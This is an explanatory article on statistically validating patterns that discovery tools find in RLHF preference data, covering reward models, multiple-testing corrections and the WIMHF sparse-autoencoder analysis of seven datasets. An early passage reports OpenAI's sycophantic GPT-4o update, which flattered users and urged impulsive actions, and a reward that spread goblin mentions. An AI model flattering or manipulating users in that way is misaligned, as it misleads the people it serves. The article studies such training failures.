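# Validating patterns that automated tools find in alignment training data

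## Preference data, automated discovery, and how a search produces false patterns

Preference data are records of which of two texts a person liked better. Developers of language models collect them in large numbers because people can easily judge which answer is more helpful, but find it very hard to write down a rule for deciding. The developers then train models to produce more of what people chose. The datasets are too big for anyone to read through, so several research groups have built discovery tools, which find possible patterns in the data without starting from a list and describe them in plain words, such as "annotators vote against refusals".

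Some of these reports are true. Others are due to chance, describe the wrong property of the text, or attribute one property's effect to another. A tool that examines thousands of candidates and reports the striking ones will produce all three kinds of error, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many chance findings to expect.

### From a pair to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label marking which response the annotator preferred. In an invented example, the prompt asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. Response A answers in two plain sentences: yes, cool it quickly and freeze it in a sealed bag. Response B gives the same advice as a bulleted list, adds a line on reheating, and ends with a smiling emoji. The annotator picks B.

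Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, treat a dataset of such pairs as the product of three stages: someone writes a prompt, one or more models write the responses, and an annotator supplies the label. Any stage can introduce a pattern into the data. If the model that wrote the responses tends to add emojis to its longer answers, emojis and length will be correlated before an annotator labels any pairs.

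The standard way to use the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

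The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which turns two scores into a probability of choice:

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. If the bulleted answer about rice scores 1.2 and the plain one 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that the annotator picks the bulleted answer is 73%. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is 0.31 here and would be 1.31 if the scores were swapped.

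That loss doesn't depend on why the annotator chose the response. The annotator may have wanted only the line on reheating, but training raises the score of the whole response. Over many pairs, the reward model learns whatever properties help separate chosen responses from rejected ones, possibly including emojis. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the pairs without a separate reward model, but it leaves the same ambiguity about why a response was chosen.

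This is why developers want a readable account of their data. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can predict which response a judge will prefer and still give no insight into why. Two incidents at OpenAI show the harm that can result. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began rolling it back three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal as one likely contributor. The signal was built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

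In the other incident, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward scored responses containing the creature words higher than responses to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to responses written without the personality's instructions. The reward signals in the two incidents were not strictly preference pairs, but both rewarded something nobody had meant to reward, and OpenAI worked out the cause only after users had seen the result.

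### Four things that "this pattern is real" can mean

Suppose a discovery tool analyzes a dataset of pairs like the one about rice and reports that annotators prefer responses with emojis. This finding combines four separate claims, and evidence for one may barely support the others.

The most modest claim is about association: responses with emojis win more often than responses without them in the population, meaning all the pairs that the same prompt sources, response-writing models and annotators could have produced. The pairs in hand are only a sample of that population, so the claim has to be tested on further pairs that played no part in the search.

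The description of a pattern can be wrong even when the association is real, because many tools start from something numerical and name it afterwards. Movva and colleagues, for instance, take features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a text's numerical representation as a few active features) and ask a language model to describe each one. A feature labelled "uses emojis" might respond to cheerful sign-offs of any kind. To check a description, an annotator or a second model marks new pairs using the description alone, and the analyst measures how well those marks predict where the feature is active. This measure is called the description's fidelity. Movva and colleagues discard descriptions that fail such a test, but still advise practitioners to treat the remaining ones as a starting point for looking at examples.

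A further, causal claim is that annotators chose these responses *because of* the emojis. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, note that the options in a choice typically differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which factor drove the decision. The two answers about rice differ in layout, length and content as well as in the emoji. A confounder is a third factor that produces an association between a feature and the preferences, and the line on reheating is a plausible one here.

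Movva and colleagues found that responses emphasising sustainability in the Community Alignment dataset had a win rate 34 percentage points lower, after adjusting for length. They read the examples and concluded that sustainability had nothing to do with what those prompts asked. If so, annotators were rejecting irrelevant content rather than sustainability itself. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Settling such a question requires a counterfactual edit, a rewrite that changes one feature and keeps the rest as constant as possible. For example, a researcher could delete the emoji from Response B, change nothing else, and ask annotators again.

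The last claim is that the trained model will pick up the pattern and use more emojis. This can be true even when the causal claim is false. Movva and colleagues point out in a footnote that models can learn features that don't cause people's choices. If annotators choose responses for the reheating advice, and those responses also happen to contain emojis, then "annotators like emojis" is wrong about the annotators but may still be a useful warning about what the model will learn.

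The only direct evidence on that point comes from training a model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this at a realistic scale in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using the open model Llama-3.1-8B and the open preference dataset Dolci. From the pairs alone, they calculated which groups of features appeared more in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. They then ran DPO and compared the model's responses before and after. When the analysis started from features of the responses and scanned the whole dataset, the predictions closely matched the outcomes, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for) of 0.9. When it started from particular kinds of prompt, $R^2$ fell to 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues think this is to be expected, since the prompt groups often made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to shift behaviour noticeably.

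Overall, preference data predict fairly well what a model will learn, but it is harder to be sure about any single pattern. Bhalla and colleagues filtered examples of questionable fan fiction out of the preference data, but DPO still pushed the model somewhat toward such fiction. They found a larger cluster of similar examples in the data from an earlier stage of training.

Movva and colleagues changed the labels instead. On data from LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, they took up to 1,000 pairs in which one response refused a harmful request and swapped the labels so that the refusal won. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 8.9% without the change and 25% for guessing. The labels on those pairs clearly affected what the model learned about safety. It is less clear whether the model was learning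 specifically from the refusals, since swapping a label also reverses the credit for every other difference between the two responses.

### What a single test measures

Suppose the emoji report is based on 100 pairs in which exactly one response contains an emoji, and that response won in 61 of them. The null hypothesis is that there is no effect, which here means the emoji response wins half the time. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from an even split, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation are correct. For 61 wins in 100, the p-value is 0.035, which is "statistically significant" by the usual convention of 0.05 or below.

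A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't measure how probable that hypothesis is. People often misread a p-value of 0.035 as a 3.5% chance that the pattern is false. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 such misreadings. It also describes an assumption that most textbook definitions omit, which is that nobody used interim results to decide which analyses to present. A discovery tool is designed to use results in this way, so its p-values, taken at face value from the data it searched, don't have their usual meaning.

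A small p-value does not imply a large effect. A win rate of 51% over 20,000 pairs gives a p-value of about 0.005, but few developers would change anything because of such a small difference.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. If responses with emoji truly win 60% of the time, a test on 100 pairs at the 0.05 threshold has a power of about 46%, so it misses the effect more often than not. With 200 pairs, the power is about 79%. Power depends on the number of pairs that show the feature, which can be small for a rare feature even in an enormous dataset.

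Overfitting means fitting a model or a description to the chance features of one sample. Lambert notes that people who train reward models usually go through their preference pairs only once to avoid this. Searches also overfit. Out of 1,000 candidate descriptions, the one that best separates chosen from rejected responses in one dataset probably ranks first partly by luck, and its effect will tend to shrink on new pairs (the winner's curse). The standard protection is to use held-out data, which means the analyst sets some pairs aside before the search begins and uses them only to test what the search proposed.

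Bhalla and colleagues kept only those patterns whose effect had the same sign on two separate halves of the data. This check is weaker than a replication because both halves had also been used to rank the patterns. If a feature with no real effect reaches a p-value of 0.05 on the full dataset by luck, it will show the same sign in two equal halves about 95% of the time, so the check removes hardly any false findings of this kind. The comparison with the trained model's behaviour is much better evidence.

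Testing on held-out pairs doesn't rule out confounding either. Responses about sustainability would presumably also lose on held-out pairs from the same source, for the same reason.

### One thousand candidates

Suppose the tool tests 1,000 candidate features, 50 of which are really associated with annotators' choices, and each test has 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05. The tests will detect about 40 of the 50 real features, but they will also pass 5% of the other 950, or about 47. More than half of the roughly 87 features the tool reports as significant will therefore be false, even though each test has the intended 5% false positive rate.

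There is no paradox here. The 5% is the share of null features that slip through. The share of *reported* features that are false is another quantity, and it depends on how many real ones there were to find. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the formula. With $R$ for the ratio of real to null relationships among those tested, and $\alpha$ for the threshold,

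$$\text{share of findings that are true} = \frac{\text{power} \times R}{\text{power} \times R + \alpha}$$

In the example, $R$ is 50/950, or about 0.053, and the formula gives 46%. A finding is more likely true than false only when power times $R$ exceeds $\alpha$. Here that product is 0.042, just below the $\alpha$ of 0.05.

The share of findings that are false depends heavily on the assumptions. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* repeats the calculation with 100 true hypotheses in 1,000 and gets 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of the findings are false. With power at 30%, a common level in neuroscience, 60% are false. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* also gets 36%, from simulated experiments in which a tenth of the effects were real. In a more extreme example, Ioannidis considers 100,000 gene variants, of which ten matter.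 A variant that only just reaches significance then has about a 0.12% chance of being one of the ten.

Discovery tools can face a multiple-testing problem similar to the one in genetics. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) considers an autoencoder with 32,000 features. Even if none of them were related to the label, 1,600 would be expected to pass a significance threshold of 0.05 by chance.

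### Two corrections, worked by hand

In practice nobody knows how many of the candidates are real, so a correction has to work without that number. Common corrections control one of two error rates. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false finding across all the tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected proportion of reported findings that are false.

Bonferroni's correction controls the FWER, the chance of any false positive. With $m$ tests at threshold $\alpha$, that chance is at most $m\alpha$, so the analyst tests each hypothesis at $\alpha/m$ instead. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) points out that the exact threshold for fully independent tests is barely looser, despite the common complaint that Bonferroni is too strict because it allows for the worst possible dependence between tests. For ten tests with $\alpha = 0.05$, the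 exact threshold is 0.0051 rather than 0.005.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR). It sorts the $n$ p-values in increasing order, finds the largest rank $c$ at which the p-value is at most $c/n$ times the target rate, and keeps every result up to that rank.

Suppose the tool tested ten features, such as emojis, bullet points and exclamation marks, in pairs like the one about rice, and produced the p-values in the table. The target is 0.05 for both methods.

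| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Kept by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | both |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | both |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.025 | neither |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.030 | neither |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.035 | neither |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.040 | neither |
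| 9 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.045 | neither |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.050 | neither |

Without any correction five features would pass. Bonferroni keeps two and Benjamini-Hochberg four.

The sliding threshold is based on an estimate of the share of kept findings that are false. If the analyst keeps every feature with a p-value up to 0.018, only 10 × 0.018 = 0.18 false findings would be expected even if all ten null hypotheses were true. Four features pass that cut-off, so the estimated share is 0.18 out of 4, or 4.5%, which is under the target. Raising the cut-off to 0.03 admits a fifth feature, but the estimate becomes 0.3 out of 5, or 6%.

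Benjamini-Hochberg has considerably more power than Bonferroni. For simplicity, assume that the tests on the 1,000 features are independent and that 50 features have real effects of equal size. At Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00005, the tests find only about five of the 50. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% finds about 14, with fewer than one false finding on average. The choice between them depends on how the list will be used. If a developer will flip labels or delete data based on each finding, even one false entry can do a lot of harm, so the FWER is the natural thing to control. If the list goes to a researcher who will read examples anyway, a few false entries do little harm.

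The original proof for Benjamini-Hochberg requires independent p-values wherever the null hypothesis is true, but features of text are seldom independent (responses with emojis tend to have exclamation marks too). Later proofs extend the guarantee to certain kinds of positive dependence, but not all. When every null hypothesis is true, the FDR equals the FWER, so Benjamini-Hochberg is no more lenient than a method that controls the FWER if the dataset contains no real patterns. Both methods address only chance findings. Confounded patterns and patterns with the wrong description can pass either method because their p-values are genuinely small.

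In Bonferroni's correction, $n$ has to be the number of tests made. If a tool had tested 1,000 features and displayed only the ten in the table, the threshold would be 0.00005, and none of their p-values would be close to it.

### Tests that nobody runs

Counting the tests is harder than it sounds, because some of the ones that matter never take place.

An analyst has 400 pairs in which exactly one response contains an emoji, 50 from each of eight topics. Overall, the emojis make no difference. While browsing the pairs, the analyst notices that emojis seem to do well on cooking questions like the one about rice, finds this plausible because cooking is an informal subject, and tests that topic alone. The emoji response wins 33 of the 50 pairs, for a p-value of 0.033. The analyst accurately reports having run one test.

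But if emojis had done well on travel questions, the analyst would have tested travel, and informality would have explained that result equally well. If emojis have no effect on any topic, the chance that at least one of the eight shows a split as lopsided as 33 to 17 is about 23%, which is a much better estimate of the error rate here than 3.3%. Even 23% is too low if the analyst would also have been willing to switch from emojis to exclamation marks, or to leave out very long responses.

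*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes this problem in scientific research generally. When the details of an analysis depend on the data, there are many potential comparisons, even if the researcher performs only one, had a hypothesis beforehand and was not fishing for results. This can happen without dishonesty, and the analyst in the example may not even realize they made a choice.

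Ioannidis's calculation can account for this with a term $u$, the share of analyses that would not have produced findings under a fixed plan but end up as findings anyway. With $u$ at 10%, the 1,000 features yield 41 true findings and about 138 false ones, and the share of true findings drops from 46% to 23%. Neither Bonferroni nor Benjamini-Hochberg can correct this, since both start from p-values that are already too small. An automated agent that picks each new hypothesis after seeing the last result makes many such data-dependent choices. E-values, a different measure of evidence, are one response.

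Discovery tools that use a language model to mark which response in a pair shows more of a feature introduce further choices, because somebody has to select the model and write its instructions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined these choices for text annotation in general, not for preference pairs specifically, and found that defensible configurations could still produce wrong conclusions, even with the top-performing models. It proposes registering all the configurations in advance and reporting the results from each, which leaves little room for selecting a preferred result afterwards.

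That proposal can also be applied to texts other than those in the study. For the emoji pattern, the analyst would write down which prompts to include, what counts as an emoji, which model does the marking and with what instructions, and whether to adjust for length before anyone opens the held-out pairs. If the plan names one configuration and the analyst sticks to it, the result is a single test.

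## Sparse features in seven preference datasets

A plan made before anyone sees the labels is easier to keep to if the tool that generates the patterns doesn't use the labels either. What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF), which Movva and colleagues used to find the refusal and sustainability patterns, mostly works this way. It learns 32 features from the texts, describes them in words, and only then compares them with the annotators' choices. This label-blind discovery removes a large part of the multiple-testing problem.

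Movva and colleagues ran WIMHF on seven datasets and focused on five: LMArena, Community Alignment, PRISM, HH-RLHF, and Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. The other two were PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. Annotators for Community Alignment and PRISM talked with language models about values, while HH-RLHF is an older dataset about helpful and harmless answers. The researchers removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding questions, because correctness might dominate people's choice between answers and text embeddings probably don't encode it.

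### Learning the features

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers (1,536 of them here) and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. WIMHF embeds both responses and subtracts one list from the other:

$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$$

For the two answers about rice, the difference reflects the bullets, the emoji and the line on reheating, but that information is spread across all 1,536 numbers in a way nobody can read.

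The sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes the difference readable. Its encoder computes 32 values from $e_\Delta$ and sets most of them to zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild $e_\Delta$ from the few that remain. Leaving out constant terms,

$$z = \text{strongest}(W_{\text{enc}}\, e_\Delta), \qquad \hat{e}_\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}\, z$$

Training adjusts the two matrices to bring $\hat{e}_\Delta$ close to $e_\Delta$. Only about four of the 32 values are kept for an average pair, so the network reconstructs $e_\Delta$ best when each value represents a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as whether a response uses lists or prose. These differences may not match human concepts, so the descriptions need to be tested separately.

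The limit of four is an average over each batch of pairs, so a pair of very different responses can use more features than a pair of similar ones. An extra term in the training loss makes the first eight features rebuild the difference on their own, which encourages a mix of broad and specific features.

In many SAEs, a feature's value is zero or positive. Movva and colleagues also allow negative values. A positive value means that Response A shows more of the property, and a negative value means that Response B does. An emoji feature would be negative for the rice pair. When values couldn't be negative, the network tended to learn each concept twice, once for each response.

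Thirty-two features is very few compared with the tens of thousands that researchers use to study the inside of language models. Movva and colleagues also tried up to 128. On Community Alignment, the increase produced 72 distinct, well-described features instead of 24, but also more near-duplicates. Across the datasets, it did not improve predictions of the annotators' choices. Using few features keeps the number of tests low, but a rare pattern may not get a feature of its own.

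To test whether the features depend on arbitrary choices, the paper repeats the HH-RLHF analysis with a different embedding model and, separately, a different random seed. It then matches each feature to the one with the most similar description in the other run. Most of the matches it lists are close. However, this method gives every feature a match, even when nothing similar exists, and the paper reports examples instead of a match rate. One listed match pairs a feature about withholding instructions for harmful or rude acts with one about brief answers without detail, which is a rather different idea.

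### Testing the descriptions

To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs drawn from the top 5% of the feature's values and writes a short description of how the two responses differ. It does this five times with different pairs, which gives five candidate descriptions.

A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then checks each candidate description on 300 held-out pairs in which the feature is active. It marks each pair +1 if the description fits Response A better, −1 if it fits Response B better, and 0 if it fits neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. WIMHF keeps the candidate with the highest fidelity, and drops the feature if that correlation is not significant at 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction across features. This left between 16 features (PKU-SafeRLHF) and 31 features (Community Alignment) per dataset.

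This is a fairly low bar. With 300 pairs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.058, so a correlation of 0.18 is enough to meet the corrected p-value threshold of 0.0016 for 32 tests. A description that barely passes therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in its feature. Movva and colleagues report an average fidelity of 0.33, or about 11% of the variation. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because the marks take three values while the features vary continuously. The SAE still does much better than simpler ways of splitting up the embeddings. Principal components, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation, averaged 0.13.

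Choosing the best of five descriptions makes the test even easier to pass, because the same scores are used to choose the description and to test it. The paper describes no second test on fresh pairs. If all five candidates were worthless and their errors independent, the best would still score about 0.07 on average, which is 1.16 standard errors above zero. The procedure also makes up to 160 comparisons, five for each feature, but the correction accounts for only 32. If every description were worthless, the chance that at least one passed would be about 12% instead of the intended 5%. Correcting for all 160 would raise the required correlation from 0.18 to 0.21.

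Picking the best of five candidates helps poor descriptions more than worthless ones. A single description with a true fidelity of 0.12 has about a 14% chance of passing, but the best of five such descriptions has about a 53% chance. The 53% is an upper limit, because five descriptions of the same feature will often be near-paraphrases with correlated scores. A description with a fidelity of 0.6 is not at risk of failing either way.

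Scoring the winning description again on new pairs would fix this. According to the documentation for Movva's *HypotheSAEs*, an earlier tool from the same group, 40,000 annotations by GPT-5 mini cost $3.50. Retesting 32 descriptions on 300 pairs each would take 9,600 annotations. That would cost a few dollars per dataset, even if pairs of responses are several times longer than the restaurant reviews used for that estimate.

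### From features to choices

Only now do the labels come in. For each feature $j$ that survived, WIMHF fits a logistic regression:

$$P(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the annotator preferred Response A, $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count between the responses, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with the annotator's choice when the length difference is held constant.

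Movva and colleagues translate this into a change in win rate, which is the predicted chance that A wins when A shows more of the feature, minus the chance that A wins when B does. A change of −31% therefore means that responses with the feature win about 35% of the time and their opponents about 65%. Readers can easily misread the figure as a win rate of 19%, 31 points below an even split.

The regression uses the feature's numerical values, and the description plays no part in it. This leaves a gap between what the test establishes and the sentence that people will quote. If a description correlates with its feature at $r_1$, and the feature correlates with the choice at $r_2$, both positive, the description is guaranteed to correlate positively with the choice only when

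$$r_1^2 + r_2^2 > 1$$

With $r_1$ at 0.33, $r_2$ would have to exceed 0.94, and no feature of real preference data will come close to that. Most descriptions probably point the right way, but the regression doesn't prove it. HypotheSAEs checks this by having a language model mark held-out texts using only the descriptions, then testing those marks against the labels.

### Why it helps that the search was blind

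If every label in the LMArena data were replaced with a coin flip, WIMHF would still learn the same 32 features and write the same descriptions, because neither step uses the labels. The same 22 features would pass the fidelity test. Each regression would then test a hypothesis fixed in advance, so a Bonferroni correction would only need to cover 22 tests. With a threshold of 0.05/22, or 0.0023, the chance of reporting even one false association would be at most 5%.

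This holds even if the regressions reuse the pairs that trained the SAE. The paper does not specify which pairs they use, and the documentation for the code, Movva's *What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF)*, lists the columns for splitting the data into training and validation sets as optional. This omission matters much less here than it would for a tool that writes its hypotheses after seeing the labels, because testing those hypotheses on the same labels would be circular.

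The protection is limited, however, partly because the p-values assume that the pairs are independent. One annotator may label hundreds of pairs, and Community Alignment supplies four responses to each prompt, so the data are less informative than the number of pairs suggests and the p-values are probably too small. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives a similar warning about its own viewer of preference data, recommending that z-scores be used to rank features and not as literal p-values. Resampling whole annotators or prompts instead of single pairs would give more accurate error bars.

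The labels also influenced some of the settings. Movva and colleagues kept to 32 features partly because adding more didn't improve the prediction of choices, and they found that embedding the prompts as well as the responses made little difference to prediction. These decisions can't have favoured any feature much over another, especially as all seven datasets share the same settings.

Ranking is a bigger concern, because readers look first at the largest effects, which are the most likely to be inflated by luck (the winner's curse). More data reduces this inflation. If a feature is active in 10,000 pairs, the standard error of the change in win rate is about one percentage point, so luck could account for much of a 3-point effect but not much of a 31-point one. The next section covers how to correct for this.

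The choice of controls matters even with unlimited data. Without the adjustment for word count, features that mostly track length appear among the preferences. The adjustment makes sense for a feature like Markdown formatting, where the question is whether annotators like headings and bold text or just longer answers. It makes less sense for refusals, which are short by nature, so holding length constant may remove part of what annotators were reacting to. The adjusted and unadjusted estimates measure different things and neither is wrong, but an analyst who tried both and reported the more striking one would lose the protection that blindness provided.

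### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested how well all 32 feature values together predict choices, and compared the result with a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B. They measured AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random pair that Response A won than to a random pair that Response A lost. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Averaged over the five main datasets, the AUC was 0.672 for the sparse features and 0.766 for the reward model.

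The results vary widely around the average. The last column of the table shows how many of the features with an acceptable description were individually significant after correction.

| Dataset | AUC, sparse features | AUC, reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing | Features that predict choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% | 7 of 22 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% | 13 of 23 |
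| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% | 29 of 31 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% | 12 of 25 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% | 15 of 24 |

On LMArena, the features capture nearly everything that the reward model can predict. On HH-RLHF they miss most of it, so a developer who read only the list of features would have a poor idea of what a reward model learns from that dataset. Some of the missing information may concern how well a response fits its prompt. Movva and colleagues raised the AUC of an embedding-based predictor on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674 by adding interactions between prompt and response.

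The number of significant features can be misleading, because even small effects can be significant in a large dataset. In Community Alignment, the largest dataset, 29 of 31 features were significant. Three of the 31 have estimated effects of two points or less, so at least one of those three was significant.

Good prediction is evidence that the features, taken together, are associated with the choices. The AUC doesn't measure whether the features' descriptions are accurate, since it would be the same if every description were wrong. To test the descriptions, Movva and colleagues used a part of Community Alignment in which annotators had written down why they chose a response. WIMHF did not use these explanations. A language model judged whether any of the four features active in a pair matched the annotator's reason, and found a match in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs. For four random inactive features,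 the rate was 33.3%.

The high baseline suggests that many descriptions are broad enough to match a reason by accident. The comparison also slightly favors WIMHF. Active features describe something that differs between the two responses, and annotators naturally mention such differences, so these features would match more often than inactive ones even if they had no influence on the choice. The judge was also instructed to ignore direction, so a feature about avoiding a topic counts as a match for an annotator who liked that topic. The result is therefore decent evidence that the descriptions refer to things annotators notice, but weak evidence about what they prefer.

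Three outside machine learning researchers also rated 47 of the strongest features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test", which seems fair, because a description can be clear but still false.

### Refusals on LMArena

The feature with the largest effect on LMArena, at −31%, is described as "refuses user's request". In the pairs where this feature is strongest, one model declines a sexual or otherwise harmful request, the other complies, and the annotator nearly always picks the one that complied. This is one of the best-supported findings in the paper, because the effect is far too large to be chance and the examples fit the description.

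Even so, the description seems narrower than the feature. The feature is active in 16% of pairs, but a separate check with a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8% of the dataset. If both figures are about right, at least 45% of the pairs in which the "refusal" feature is active contain no explicit refusal. They may contain hedging, partial answers or changes of subject. The −31% is an average over all pairs in which the feature is active, which would also explain why it is milder than the nearly unanimous votes in the strongest examples.

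Why annotators voted against refusals is harder to determine. A refusal gives the user nothing, so annotators might vote for whichever model answered even if they have no particular taste for harmful content. But some LMArena users apparently also prefer sexually explicit content itself. Movva and colleagues found that another feature, for responses that avoid sexual descriptions or roleplay, has an effect of −14%. That effect persisted when they controlled for the refusal feature, and it didn't change when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

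### Sustainability and relevance to the prompt

The −34% effect for sustainability on Community Alignment probably comes from responses that strayed from the prompt. A single language model wrote four responses to each prompt and was asked to make them reflect "diverse values", so one of the four might stress the environment even when the prompt had nothing to do with it. In one example, a user asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommends renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. In another, a beginner wants help building a website, and the losing response begins with the environmental impact of web hosting.

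The regression can't separate the effect of irrelevance from that of sustainability itself. It adjusts only for length, and no feature directly measures whether a response fits the question, because WIMHF embeds the responses without the prompts.

Other features in the same dataset support this explanation. Responses that don't emphasise community ties gain 20 points, those that don't emphasise technology gain 19, and those that avoid an economic framing gain 14. Responses that offer cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details lose 25. It is much more plausible that the annotators dislike any theme a model has forced into an answer than that they dislike the environment, community, technology, economics and culture. The largest positive effect in the dataset, at 36 points, is for answering directly with practical suggestions instead of turning the question into an ethical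 or systemic critique.

However, when Movva and colleagues tested whether effects varied between groups of annotators, the sustainability effect varied significantly with annotators' politics ($p = 3.3 \times 10^{-7}$) and country. They don't report the direction. If irrelevance were the only cause, there would be no obvious reason for politics to matter, although annotators who care about the environment might be more forgiving of a digression about it. So people's views may well play a part, with irrelevance as the main cause.

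A direct test would add the prompt to the regression. Let $q$ be 1 when the prompt itself raises environmental questions and 0 otherwise:

$$P(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \delta\, z q + \eta\, q + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta)$$

If irrelevance explains the result, $\beta$ should be strongly negative, while $\beta + \delta$, the effect on prompts where the topic is relevant, should be close to zero or positive. Movva and colleagues don't report such a test. The test matters for training because a reward model that learns to penalize mentions of sustainability from questions about clothes may also penalize them in answers about energy policy.

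### Preferences that reverse

Each dataset has its own SAE, so feature values can't be compared directly between datasets. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues chose twelve fairly general descriptions and asked GPT-5 mini to mark which response in a pair fitted each description better, using 10,000 random pairs per dataset. They then ran the same regression on these marks. Because this tests the descriptions themselves against the labels, it is better evidence for their wording than the main analysis.

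Several preferences changed sign between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena users strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect on PRISM was a preference against it. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance and stressed harms, but Community Alignment's annotators didn't.

With up to 60 combinations of feature and dataset, a few of the 95% confidence intervals will miss the true value by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why Reddit and LMArena repeatedly fall on one side and the other three datasets on the opposite side. The share of the twelve descriptions that reverse is weak evidence of how often preferences reverse in general, because Movva and colleagues picked those descriptions for looking interesting.

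A reversal may come from differences in the jokes and prompts rather than in the annotators' tastes. People wrote the jokes on Reddit and language models wrote the ones in HH-RLHF, so the quality of the jokes may differ as much as the audience does. The prompts differ too, because PRISM encouraged its annotators to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is riskier.

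The datasets conflict sharply on safety. Responses lose 14 points on HH-RLHF for engaging with violent or illegal requests and 34 on PKU-SafeRLHF for fulfilling a harmful request, but on LMArena they lose 31 for refusing. Developers who mix these datasets, as many do, train on contradictory preferences. A finding like "annotators vote against refusals" also needs to be reported with the name of its dataset, because held-out pairs from LMArena would confirm it every time without revealing that it fails elsewhere.

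Annotators within a single dataset also disagree. On Community Alignment, using prose instead of lists has the most negative effect, at −48%, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. To check that the disagreement was real, they fitted a separate coefficient for each annotator on up to 16 conversations and predicted that person's choices in other conversations. This improved the AUC by up to 1.1%, a small but statistically significant gain.

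### Flipping 1,000 labels

In the relabelling experiment on LMArena, Movva and colleagues ranked pairs by the size of the refusal feature and flipped the labels of the top 1,000. This raised the safety accuracy of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B from 8.9% to 46.2% on RewardBench 2. Scores on the benchmark's other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

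The experiment mainly supports the last of the four claims that "this pattern is real" can include, that a model will learn the pattern. The 8.9% may be the strongest evidence, because guessing would score 25%. The reward model trained on the original labels had therefore learned to rank unsafe answers above safe ones, as the pattern would predict. This evidence applies only to a reward model, since Movva and colleagues did not train a language model with it.

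The experiment also offers some support for the description, because flipping the labels on pairs chosen by a "refusal" feature changed safety scores but not other scores. It can't show why annotators voted as they did, because the flipped labels are no longer their votes.

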